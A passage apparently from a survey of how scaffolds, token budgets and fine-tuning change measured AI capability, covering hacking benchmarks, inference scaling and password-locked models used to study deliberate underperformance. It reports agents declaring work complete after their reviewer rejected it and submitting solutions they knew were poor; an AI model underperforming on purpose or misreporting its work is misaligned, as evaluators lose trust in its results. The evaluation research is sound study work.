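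A compute-equivalent gain can also be large because performance rises slowly with compute. If a tenfold increase in compute added only 2 points in the example above, the same 14-point improvement would be worth 10 million times the compute. Davidson and colleagues encountered this problem with Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific text. Their straight-line method gave a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark when Minerva also used majority voting, and they said that some estimates of this kind looked implausibly high.

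The gains from separate enhancements also cannot simply be multiplied to estimate their combined effect. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added six enhancements, one after another, to AlphaCode, a model for programming competitions. Its success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but three of the six steps slightly lowered it.

Epoch AI, an AI research group, later estimated the gain from reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length before answering. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Estimates on two mathematics benchmarks were also on the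 order of 10 times. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on.

Epoch AI called these estimates highly uncertain. It assumed that o1 is GPT-4o with reasoning training, which OpenAI has not confirmed, and it ignored other improvements in training. Reasoning models also write much more before answering, and in a similar comparison of Claude models, this longer reasoning contributed about as much to the gain as the training did. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, so a similar gain in a dangerous skill can't be assumed without testing that skill.

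### Project Naptime

In *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) presented the hacking benchmark behind the GPT-4 Turbo figures that Barnett and Thiergart cited. They concluded that language models needed to improve before they could do well on its exploitation tests, and were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence in their current state. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test set-up was unrealistically difficult and built their own, Naptime.

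In the original set-up, the model received the full source code of a program and had to reply with a single input that would exploit or crash it. It could not write out its reasoning or test its answer. Glazunov and Brand let the model reason at length and take up to 16 steps. They gave it tools to browse the code, run calculations and watch the program as it ran. A separate component automatically checked whether an attempt had worked. They also ran independent attempts, because models were inefficient at exploring several ideas within one attempt.

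The following are average scores, out of 1, on the buffer-overflow tests. The columns for the original prompt come from Glazunov and Brand's reruns, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02, compared with 0.05 in the original paper.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
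| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Repeated attempts alone explain little of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement. With the original prompt, 20 attempts raised its score only to 0.20, and all the successes were partial solutions. A single attempt with Naptime scored far higher, and ten attempts were enough for a perfect score. Glazunov and Brand changed several things together, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from the tools and how much from the room to reason.

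The weaker models gained much less. Glazunov and Brand suggest that these models struggled to chain tool calls reliably. But part of the problem was the prompt, which did not mention that the task required finding a vulnerability. Adding one sentence to explain this raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to 0.72.

The gains were also much smaller on a second set of tests, of more complex memory errors. Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended easy solution from those tests and added a tool that detects such errors more consistently. On this corrected version, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 on one attempt with the original prompt and 0.32 with Naptime. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 0.27 to 0.22, although it did better with Naptime when it had 20 attempts. An evaluator who used the huge gain on buffer overflows to predict the gain on these related tests would have greatly overestimated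 it.

None of this made GPT-4 Turbo a capable autonomous hacker. Glazunov and Brand stressed that every test program contained a flaw, whereas a large part of real security research is finding the right place to look. Their results undermine the narrower inference that the model originally scored low because it lacked skill at the tested task. It already had that skill, but the set-up prevented it from using it.

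### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

Scaffolds could help stronger models either less or more than weaker ones. Developers now train models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, so a strong model may need less help from the software around it. On the other hand, Naptime helped the stronger models most, because they could use its tools.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compiles public results that seem to support the first view. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, a spread of 20 points. For a group containing the later Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%, a spread of 4.4 points.

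A ceiling on the benchmark could produce some of this narrowing, because a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. The effective ceiling may also be below 100%, since some SWE-bench tasks have turned out to be impossible. Comparing the odds of success is one way to allow for a ceiling. Moving from the worst scaffold to the best multiplied the odds by about 2.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.3 for the Opus group, so a ceiling at 100% would not explain all of the narrowing.

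However, both ranges mix different models. Guo and colleagues note that entries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet refer to its October 2024 version where the version is specified, but the 33.6% entry is labelled 20 June 2024, so it cannot be for that version. Without it, the Sonnet range is 49.0% to 53.6%, or 4.6 points, almost the same as for the Opus group. In the Opus group, the lowest score is from Opus 4 and the other two are from Opus 4.5, and the amount of reasoning also varied. These figures are therefore poor evidence that scaffold effects have shrunk.

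Guo and colleagues found much wider spreads on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents complete tasks through a computer's command line. GPT-5.3-Codex ranged from 64.7% to 78.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 from 58.0% to 76.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% to 80.2%. These models' best scores are about as high as those of the Opus group on SWE-bench, so scoring near the top of a benchmark does not by itself make the spread small. However, the scores come from public leaderboard entries, which may differ in prompts and budgets as well as scaffolds.

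#### Two more controlled comparisons

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the effect of scaffolds more directly. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The study ran five models three times per question with each of three scaffolds: ReAct, a planner-actor-rater team, and a scaffold that writes a complete plan before acting. Before collecting the data, Starace registered a prediction that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models.

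On the easier questions, the three Claude models fitted the prediction. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the weakest of them, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, in the same order. Opus 4.7 rose from 56% with ReAct to 84% with the team of three roles. Its small gap on the easier questions may well be a ceiling effect, since it already scored 83% there with ReAct and no model in the study did much better than 85%.

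The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software error, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so the comparison with it measures the combined effect of the tools and the loop. Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode to control costs, which may have left more room for a scaffold to improve their results. Outside the Claude family, the gap for GPT-5.5 was only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. The study gives good reason to doubt that scaffold effects always shrink as models become more capable, but it does not establish that they grow.

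Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that the choice of scaffold can still affect scores after the best agents have reached the top of a benchmark. Their corrected version of CORE-Bench contains 39 tasks in which an agent must reproduce results from a scientific paper's code. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex CLI but only 51.3% with the CORE-Agent scaffold. But CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 100% with it and 82.1% with OpenCode. The exact percentages are uncertain with so few tasks, but the 44-point gap for GPT-5.4 is too large to be due to chance.

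The run records help explain the difference. When code failed, agents that found the cause and fixed it directly succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those that rewrote the code from scratch. Agents made direct fixes far more often in Codex CLI than in CORE-Agent. In CORE-Agent, they also tended to read results from images of graphs, which often went wrong when they did it as a fallback.

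For both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, each task was solved with at least one of the tested scaffolds. A tester who used only one scaffold could have mistaken many of its failures for limits of the model. Part of this result comes from having more attempts, since repeated runs with one scaffold would probably also solve different tasks. But the failures with any one scaffold were still clearly a poor guide to what the models could not do.

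#### METR's scaffolds and the commercial ones

Critics have raised the same problem about METR's time horizons. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of the recent progress in coding came from Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR's own scaffold is "almost certainly worse". A commenter writing for METR pointed out in reply that METR had tested both products.

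In those tests, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. It then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data to see how often each scaffold produced the longer one. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times the token budget barely changed its preliminary result.

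METR's explanation is that people mostly use the commercial products interactively, whereas METR's tasks leave the agent to work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its original plan to the end and submitted a solution it had already found to be poor. Claude Code also produced the lowest score for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, so a developer's own product is not always the best scaffold for an unattended test.

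The comparison makes it less likely that METR greatly underestimated these two models by avoiding the commercial scaffolds, though a different scaffold might still do better. METR acknowledged that its versions of both products were rough and that more prompting against giving up early might help moderately. It also used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the model designed for Codex, but doubted that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon.

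These comparisons suggest that competent general scaffolds often give similar results, but a scaffold that suits a model poorly can still hide much of a strong model's ability. Testers cannot tell from a low score whether this has happened. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, which is an easy way to check whether a result depends on the scaffold.

Attackers may also be able to automate the search for a better scaffold. Hao and colleagues built a system in which one agent reads the records of another agent's runs, works out why that agent failed, and rewrites its instructions, tools and procedures. The resulting scaffolds consistently beat ones designed by people in 13 test settings across four fields. The system needs practice tasks that a program can grade, and hacking exercises are among the easiest dangerous tasks to grade that way.

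## How the compute allowed in a test changes measured capability

Testers almost always limit how much work a model may do on a problem, usually by capping the tokens it can read and write in one attempt. A model that reaches the cap scores zero, the same as a model that could never have solved the problem. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million in hacking tests lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

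### A failure as a cut-off observation

Statisticians call an observation "censored" if they stopped watching before the event happened. At the end of a five-year medical study, for example, the researchers know only that a surviving patient lived for at least five years. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats agents' runs the same way. If an agent needs *T* tokens to succeed and the cap is *C*, the tester learns *T* when the agent succeeds, but only that *T* is greater than *C* when the run reaches the cap. The agent might have needed another thousand tokens or another billion, or it might never have succeeded.

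Suppose a model needs about 6 million tokens to find a particular software flaw. With a cap of 2.5 million, it will fail every time. After 50 failures, the earlier calculation for repeated failures would put its success rate at no more than about 6%. That bound is correct for runs of 2.5 million tokens but does not apply to longer ones. The test could not have revealed the capability, so the failures are not evidence that the model lacks it.

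Agents can also fail because they stop before reaching the cap. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents working on research projects each stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. A higher cap would not have helped them. The testers would have had to push them to continue, as another group did whenever GPT-5.5 stopped early. Testers therefore need to record why each run ended as well as whether it succeeded.

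### The capability curve

Testers can avoid depending on a single cap by plotting the score against the tokens used. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, build this capability curve from individual runs. For run *i*, let *s*ᵢ be the final score, which is 1 if any submitted answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Let *κ*ᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The curve for one run is then a single step:

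*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

The aggregate curve is the average over all *N* runs:

*S*(*t*) = (*S*₁(*t*) + *S*₂(*t*) + … + *S*_N(*t*)) / *N*.

To find out whether the curve is still rising at the cap, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

*g* = (*S*(cap) − *S*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

*g* is the number of percentage points the model's score would rise with a tenfold increase in tokens if it kept improving at the same rate. The paper describes a model's remaining growth as weak if *g* is below 1.

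Suppose testers run a model five times with a cap of 10 million tokens. It succeeds after 0.5 million tokens in one run, 2 million in another and 8 million in a third, and fails in the other two. The curve rises to 20% at 0.5 million tokens, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 8 million. At half the cap, or 5 million tokens, it is at 40%, so *g* is (60 − 40)/0.301, or about 66 points per tenfold increase. If the third success had come at 4 million tokens instead, the final score would still be 60%, but *g* would be zero.

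Five runs are far too few to estimate a growth rate, because one late success changes the estimate by 66 points. Even in a large test, the estimate can easily exceed the 1-point limit. McFadyen and colleagues ran each model 430 times per condition on one of their benchmarks, and two successes in the second half of the budget would be enough to class the curve as still rising.

Even if a model's success rate stays flat as the token budget grows, a larger budget may still raise it. If a task takes at least 30 million tokens, the success rate stays at zero below that budget, so a tester who stops at 10 million sees no improvement. Counting completed stages of the task would show progress sooner.

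In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) accepts a single score at a fixed budget if performance levels off at a fairly low budget. It adds that a long run is not quite a substitute for separate runs with smaller budgets. An agent told it has a day to work may plan differently from one told it has a week. The early part of McFadyen and colleagues' curves could therefore understate what a model would achieve if it were told it had few tokens.

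### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, who are mostly at AISI, tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks and added AISI's existing results from two hacking evaluations. The study covers 12 models, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took all seven tests. Budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per attempt on academic questions to 100 million on a simulated network attack. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition, using a simple ReAct scaffold that replaced older material with a summary whenever the working memory filled up.

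The models could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In one condition, the system reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. The hacking tests always reported correctness. On the other benchmarks, a separate language model ended the run if the model being tested kept submitting essentially the same answer.

The table below shows the average gains in score from raising the token budget above the largest in common use. The last column gives the equivalent gain for a tenfold increase in tokens, assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

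| Benchmark | Usual budget | Budget in the study | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
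| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The 1.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench came from a budget increase of only 37%. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, which is closer to the gain on FrontierMath than to the one on HealthBench. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a small change, but it is consistent with the curves, which show all six models still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath gain is also uncertain because the test used only 12 problems, and its margin of error is about 11 points either way.

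AISI's July 2026 post reports a much larger effect on software tasks, a rise of about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro as the token budget increases from 1 million to 10 million. This is consistent with the table because the large gains come at budgets below the table's starting point. Published Terminal-Bench results correspond to budgets of about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, depending on the task's time limit. That range covers most of AISI's interval, and the range for SWE-Bench Pro covers all of it.

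The 25% is probably a relative increase too, such as from 40% to 50%. AISI's similar figure of 22% for Humanity's Last Exam up to 5 million tokens can't mean 22 percentage points on the same data, because the average gain all the way from 64,000 tokens was only 11.9 points. On Terminal-Bench, where the models averaged about 66% at the cap, a relative increase of 25% would be about 13 points.

A tester who uses the most generous Terminal-Bench limit therefore misses very little of a model's capability, but stopping at a million tokens misses a lot. Readers often can't tell how many tokens a test allowed. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of benchmark results, and 42 did not disclose a token budget.

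A still larger budget might help most on Terminal-Bench, where 39% of the failed runs with feedback had used up their tokens, compared with about 14% on FrontierMath, 8% on Humanity's Last Exam and 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the other failed runs ended because the model was repeating itself. More tokens alone would probably not have helped in those runs, but a scaffold that pushed the model towards a new approach might have.

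### Hacking tests and time horizons

Token limits lowered measured capability only slightly in earlier evaluations. When METR introduced its time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), most models stopped improving long before they reached their token limits. They lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger token budget mostly made the tests more expensive.

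AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that since about November 2025, new models have been able to make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets on hacking tasks. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the cap from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. The total increase could carry the model past a capability threshold.

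McFadyen and colleagues found that performance generally did not level off at the higher token budgets. All ten models that attempted AISI's 71 short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early, apparently because it lacked the necessary skill, and Claude Mythos Preview did so after completing most of the attack.

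*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens improved one model's score only negligibly on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. This is some evidence against the trend of higher scores with more compute, but it is weak because the cap was doubled only once and the trend adds only a few points per doubling.

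A token cap shortens a model's measured time horizon because AISI estimates the horizon from success rates within the budget, so a success that would have come later counts as a failure. One recent model's horizon grew from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. The most capable models' horizons grew from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a developer had set its warning threshold at reliable success on eight-hour hacking tasks, these models would stay below it with the smaller budget and exceed it with the larger one.

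### Why longer tasks need more tokens

To see how much compute tasks require, AISI looked for the successful run by any model that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. The number of tokens needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task needed thousands of tokens and an hour-long task needed millions. AISI estimates that a week-long task would need billions.

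The relationship between tokens and task time is a power law, meaning that one is proportional to the other raised to a fixed exponent. AISI estimates an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0 but does not specify which quantity it applies to. If tokens are proportional to time^0.7, a task ten times as long needs about 5 times the tokens. If time is proportional to tokens^0.7, it needs about 27 times the tokens. With an exponent of 1, it needs ten times the tokens in both cases.

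*Think Fast* (2026) compared models' time horizons with their reasoning tokens and found that a tenfold longer horizon corresponded to about 15 times the tokens. This supports the view that token use grows faster than the time horizon. AISI's time horizons also support it, since 20 times the budget extended the horizon only sevenfold. However, The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and models first completed it with about 30 million tokens, which is closer to token use growing in proportion to task length.

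The sample may also make the relationship look less steep than it is, because it contains only tasks that some model solved and so leaves out the long tasks that need the most compute. AISI notes that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend and that it has checked the trend only for hacking and software tasks.

Whatever the exact exponent, a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for a risk assessment. A budget of 2.5 million tokens may be enough for a full attempt at a short exercise but only a fraction of what a model needs to attack a whole network.

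A model may need a high budget to succeed because the task is large, so such successes shouldn't be dismissed as brute force. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more tokens on the same task from using more because the task is larger. A person also needs longer to break into a network than to guess one password, and the extra hours aren't a sign of low skill.

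### One long attempt or several short ones

Testers can use a token budget serially, on one long run, or in parallel, on several independent runs. If a model had the same small chance of succeeding with every token it used, both methods would be equally likely to produce at least one success. With a success rate of *λ* per token, the chance that one run of *B* tokens fails is e^(−*λB*). The chance that ten runs of *B*/10 tokens all fail is e^(−*λB*/10) raised to the tenth power, which is also e^(−*λB*).

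Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens a model needs for a particular task varies fairly little between successful runs. If a model usually needs about 20 million tokens for a task, one run of 50 million will probably succeed, while ten runs of 5 million will probably all fail. The average success rate across many tasks still rises smoothly with the token budget, because different tasks become solvable at different budgets.

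McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total token budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the full budget, splitting the tokens across ten runs raised the share of tasks solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where the models answered without tools. It added only 6 points on Terminal-Bench and about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, the ten short runs overtook the long one only when the total budget reached somewhere between 5 million and 10 million tokens. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath than with one long run.

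Continuing a long run can also stop being worthwhile. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examined problems on which an agent can keep improving its solution. After the agent had condensed its working memory a few times, continuing improved the solution no faster than starting again and keeping the best result. On one packing problem, with a budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions beat both a single long session and ten short ones. The best way to divide the budget therefore depends on the task.

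Running the same task many times can also show whether an agent's rate of failure changes as it works through the task. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a time-horizon curve can't show this, because it combines any such change with differences in difficulty between tasks.

### Why newer models gain more

A model can improve in ways that have opposite effects on its results in a test with capped compute. McFadyen and colleagues measured three kinds of improvement. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them.

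When a new model can solve more tasks than its predecessor, a test with a low token cap tends to understate the improvement. The newly solvable tasks are often long ones whose solutions come late in a run, so the test misses many of those successes. Greater efficiency alone would make the cap less of a problem, because if a new model did exactly what its predecessor did with half the tokens, more of its successes would fit under the cap.

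On AISI's short hacking tasks, the estimated chance that a model could solve a task of average difficulty at all rose by 49 percentage points between the oldest and newest models, and reliability rose by 22 points. The newest models also used about a quarter as many tokens on the tasks they could solve. Part of that reduction depends on which tasks each model solved, but it was still about 60% on the tasks that every model could solve. Although the newer models needed fewer tokens, their success rates rose more steeply with the token budget and kept rising up to 50 million tokens.

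For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in hacking time horizons was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with a limit of 2.5 million. AISI's earlier estimate that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months used the lower limit. At these relative rates, the horizon measured with the higher limit grows about threefold (2^1.6) in the time the other doubles. If the horizons start at 14 hours with the higher limit and 2 hours with the lower, they would next reach about 42 hours and 4 hours. The test with the lower limit would therefore understate the horizon by a factor of 7 at first and by a factor of more than 10 one doubling later.

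McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained clearly more per tenfold increase in tokens on the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but found little or no such trend on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on about 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test set, so a new model that fails a task the old one solved is not necessarily weaker overall.

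*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, partly challenges this. It found that the largest useful token budget grew over time, but that the gain per token showed no consistent trend. Its data do show the relevant effect on hard tasks, where models trained with more compute gained more from each token. It also estimates that using about 25 times the test-time compute offsets a tenfold cut in training compute. At that rate, raising a cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would be equivalent to using about 8.5 times the training compute, a gain comparable to those from many of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey.

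### Who could use the extra compute

A high score at a large budget matters for misuse only if attackers could get the same performance. The tests gave models reliable feedback, which attackers may lack. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they were not. Even the lower figure is generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, including one the model later abandoned. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks.

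The feedback in hacking tests is fairly realistic, because a real attacker can also usually see whether an exploit or password has worked. The main difference is that repeated failures on a real network may alert its defenders, while failures in a test have no consequences. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the software avoids this problem.

In biology, a user may have to wait weeks to learn whether a suggestion was right, so the hacking results are a poor basis for predicting how much extra compute would help there. The closest evidence in these studies is HealthBench, on which every model's score levelled off within about 16,000 tokens. However, HealthBench consists of medical conversations without tools, so this plateau is not good evidence that extra compute wouldn't help a model design an experiment or search the scientific literature.

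An individual attacker could easily afford the large token budgets used in some hacking tests. AISI's runs with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular recommends calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, the attacker should expect to pay $200 per success. As the token budget grows, the cost per success tends to fall at first because more attempts succeed, then rise because the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants results cheaply, but a well-funded attacker who needs one particular target may be willing to spend far more.

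The testers' bill is larger because they have to run many tasks several times. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a full evaluation of 107 tasks with five runs each and a cap of 50 million tokens. At $10 a run, this would cost about $5,000 per model, a small sum for an AI company. Longer tasks would cost much more. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding existing programs, in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens. Prices per token are falling, so an attack that is too expensive when a developer releases a model may become affordable while people are still using the model.

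Shorter tests can replace part of this work. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs with a cap of 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, once they fitted a statistical model that allowed for the cut-offs. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a model would be able to solve. A developer could use the short runs to learn whether its new model is stronger than the last one, but would still need the long runs to find out whether the model can complete a particular attack.

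## How fine-tuning changes measured capability, and when it fails to reveal it

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike prompts, scaffolds and larger token budgets, so it can bring out skills that none of the testers' prompts revealed. It can also teach the model new skills, in which case a high score shows what the model can do after training, not what it could do before. If a model still fails after fine-tuning, the failure is stronger evidence that it lacks the skill when fine-tuning reliably brings out skills that models already have.

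### Models with a known hidden skill

To test fine-tuning, Greenblatt and colleagues used their password-locked models, which do a task well if the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a weaker model. They fine-tuned these models without the password and measured how much of the performance came back. If a fine-tuned model still scores lower than it does with the password, fine-tuning has failed to bring out a skill that the model certainly has.

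Four of the five tasks used pretrained models with about 7 billion weights. The models had to write programs, solve mathematics problems, explain bugs in programs, and answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects. Greenblatt and colleagues set aside 30% of the problems for fine-tuning and tested the models on a separate 20%, so memorising answers would not have helped. The demonstrations were GPT-4's solutions for the programming and mathematics tasks, and reference answers for the other two.

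| Task | Problems | Recovery after fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Close to the ceiling, with very few demonstrations |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Close to the ceiling, with very few demonstrations |
| Explaining mistakes in code | 3,726 | Fast, but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Close to the ceiling, after a few hundred demonstrations |

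On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions needed more demonstrations because a one-letter answer contains less information than a full written solution and is easier to memorise.

The shortfall on code mistakes probably came from the demonstrations. The ceiling was the score of a model improved through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers, and this model did better than one trained to copy the reference explanations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the stronger model's explanations as demonstrations, the score came very close to the ceiling. A real tester would not have had those explanations, or any sign that the score was too low.

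Poor demonstrations also limited recovery on the other tasks. With demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the fine-tuned models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below the ceiling, however many examples they saw. Anthropic had used a similar method to test Claude 3 for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from that test.

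Testers often have good demonstrations for only part of a field, so it matters whether training on one part recovers performance on the rest. In mathematics, training on a single category or difficulty level worked as well as training on all of them. Training on mathematics also restored programming ability, and vice versa. On MMLU, recovery varied by subject. These results mostly held even when each subject had its own password.

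#### When testers can only grade the answers

Sometimes nobody can supply good demonstrations, but someone can recognise a correct answer. Greenblatt and colleagues tested several kinds of reinforcement learning for this case. In one, the model wrote 640 answers per round, and they fine-tuned it on the best 64. Over 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden performance on programs and code mistakes. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model had been imitating a very weak one and rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

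The results of training depend heavily on how often the model's first answers are correct. In a hypothetical round of 640 answers, a model that is right 10% of the time produces about 64 good ones, enough to fill the round's training set. If it is right only 0.1% of the time, there is a 53% chance that the round contains no correct answer, in which case training has nothing useful to reinforce. A few mediocre demonstrations can help. When Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on some answers of intermediate quality, reinforcement learning often reached a high score in fewer steps.

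#### How far the experiment carries over

Skills hidden by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to recover, because fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially. The fifth task tested this with small models that applied a chain of simple functions to four numbers. Models that learned to hide the skill from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover it as models that learned to hide it later, but all of them recovered it, and still with a small number of demonstrations.

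Greenblatt and colleagues name several other ways their models may differ from natural cases. They had trained the models specifically to do these tasks well, which may have made good answers easier to elicit than they would be in an ordinary model. Even the weak answers were attempts to copy strong ones, which gave reinforcement learning a useful starting point. The researchers consider the results more informative about deliberate underperformance than about ordinary elicitation failures, where the model has no good answer ready to give.

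*The Elicitation Game* tested more methods on models of this kind, including a new type whose hidden skills were harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden skill in both types, while steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On programming, only fine-tuning worked on the new type. Combining methods also appeared to help. The paper recommends fine-tuning whenever testers have enough access to do it.

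It is a little surprising that prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, because Greenblatt and colleagues found that including solved examples in the prompt was sometimes not enough on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The results probably differ because a prompt's effect depends on why the model is underperforming, which testers of a real model don't know. Fine-tuning did well in both studies, so it is the safer choice when the cause is unclear.

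### Bringing out a skill or teaching one

If fine-tuning a model on one solved programming problem raises its score on hundreds of other problems close to the ceiling, the model must already have had most of the skill, because a single solution does not contain the methods needed for the others.

The same reasoning applies to training on a few hundred multiple-choice answers. The correct answers to 512 questions with four options contain at most 1,024 bits, as much as 128 characters of plain text. This is far too little to teach the law, medicine and history that the other questions cover. The training can get the model to answer as well as it can, but the knowledge has to come from somewhere else.

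Testers can easily misread small gains from fine-tuning. As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the weak model's poor answers, which could not have taught them anything. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four main tasks, apparently because almost any further training weakened the password lock a little. This effect was much smaller than the gain from good demonstrations.

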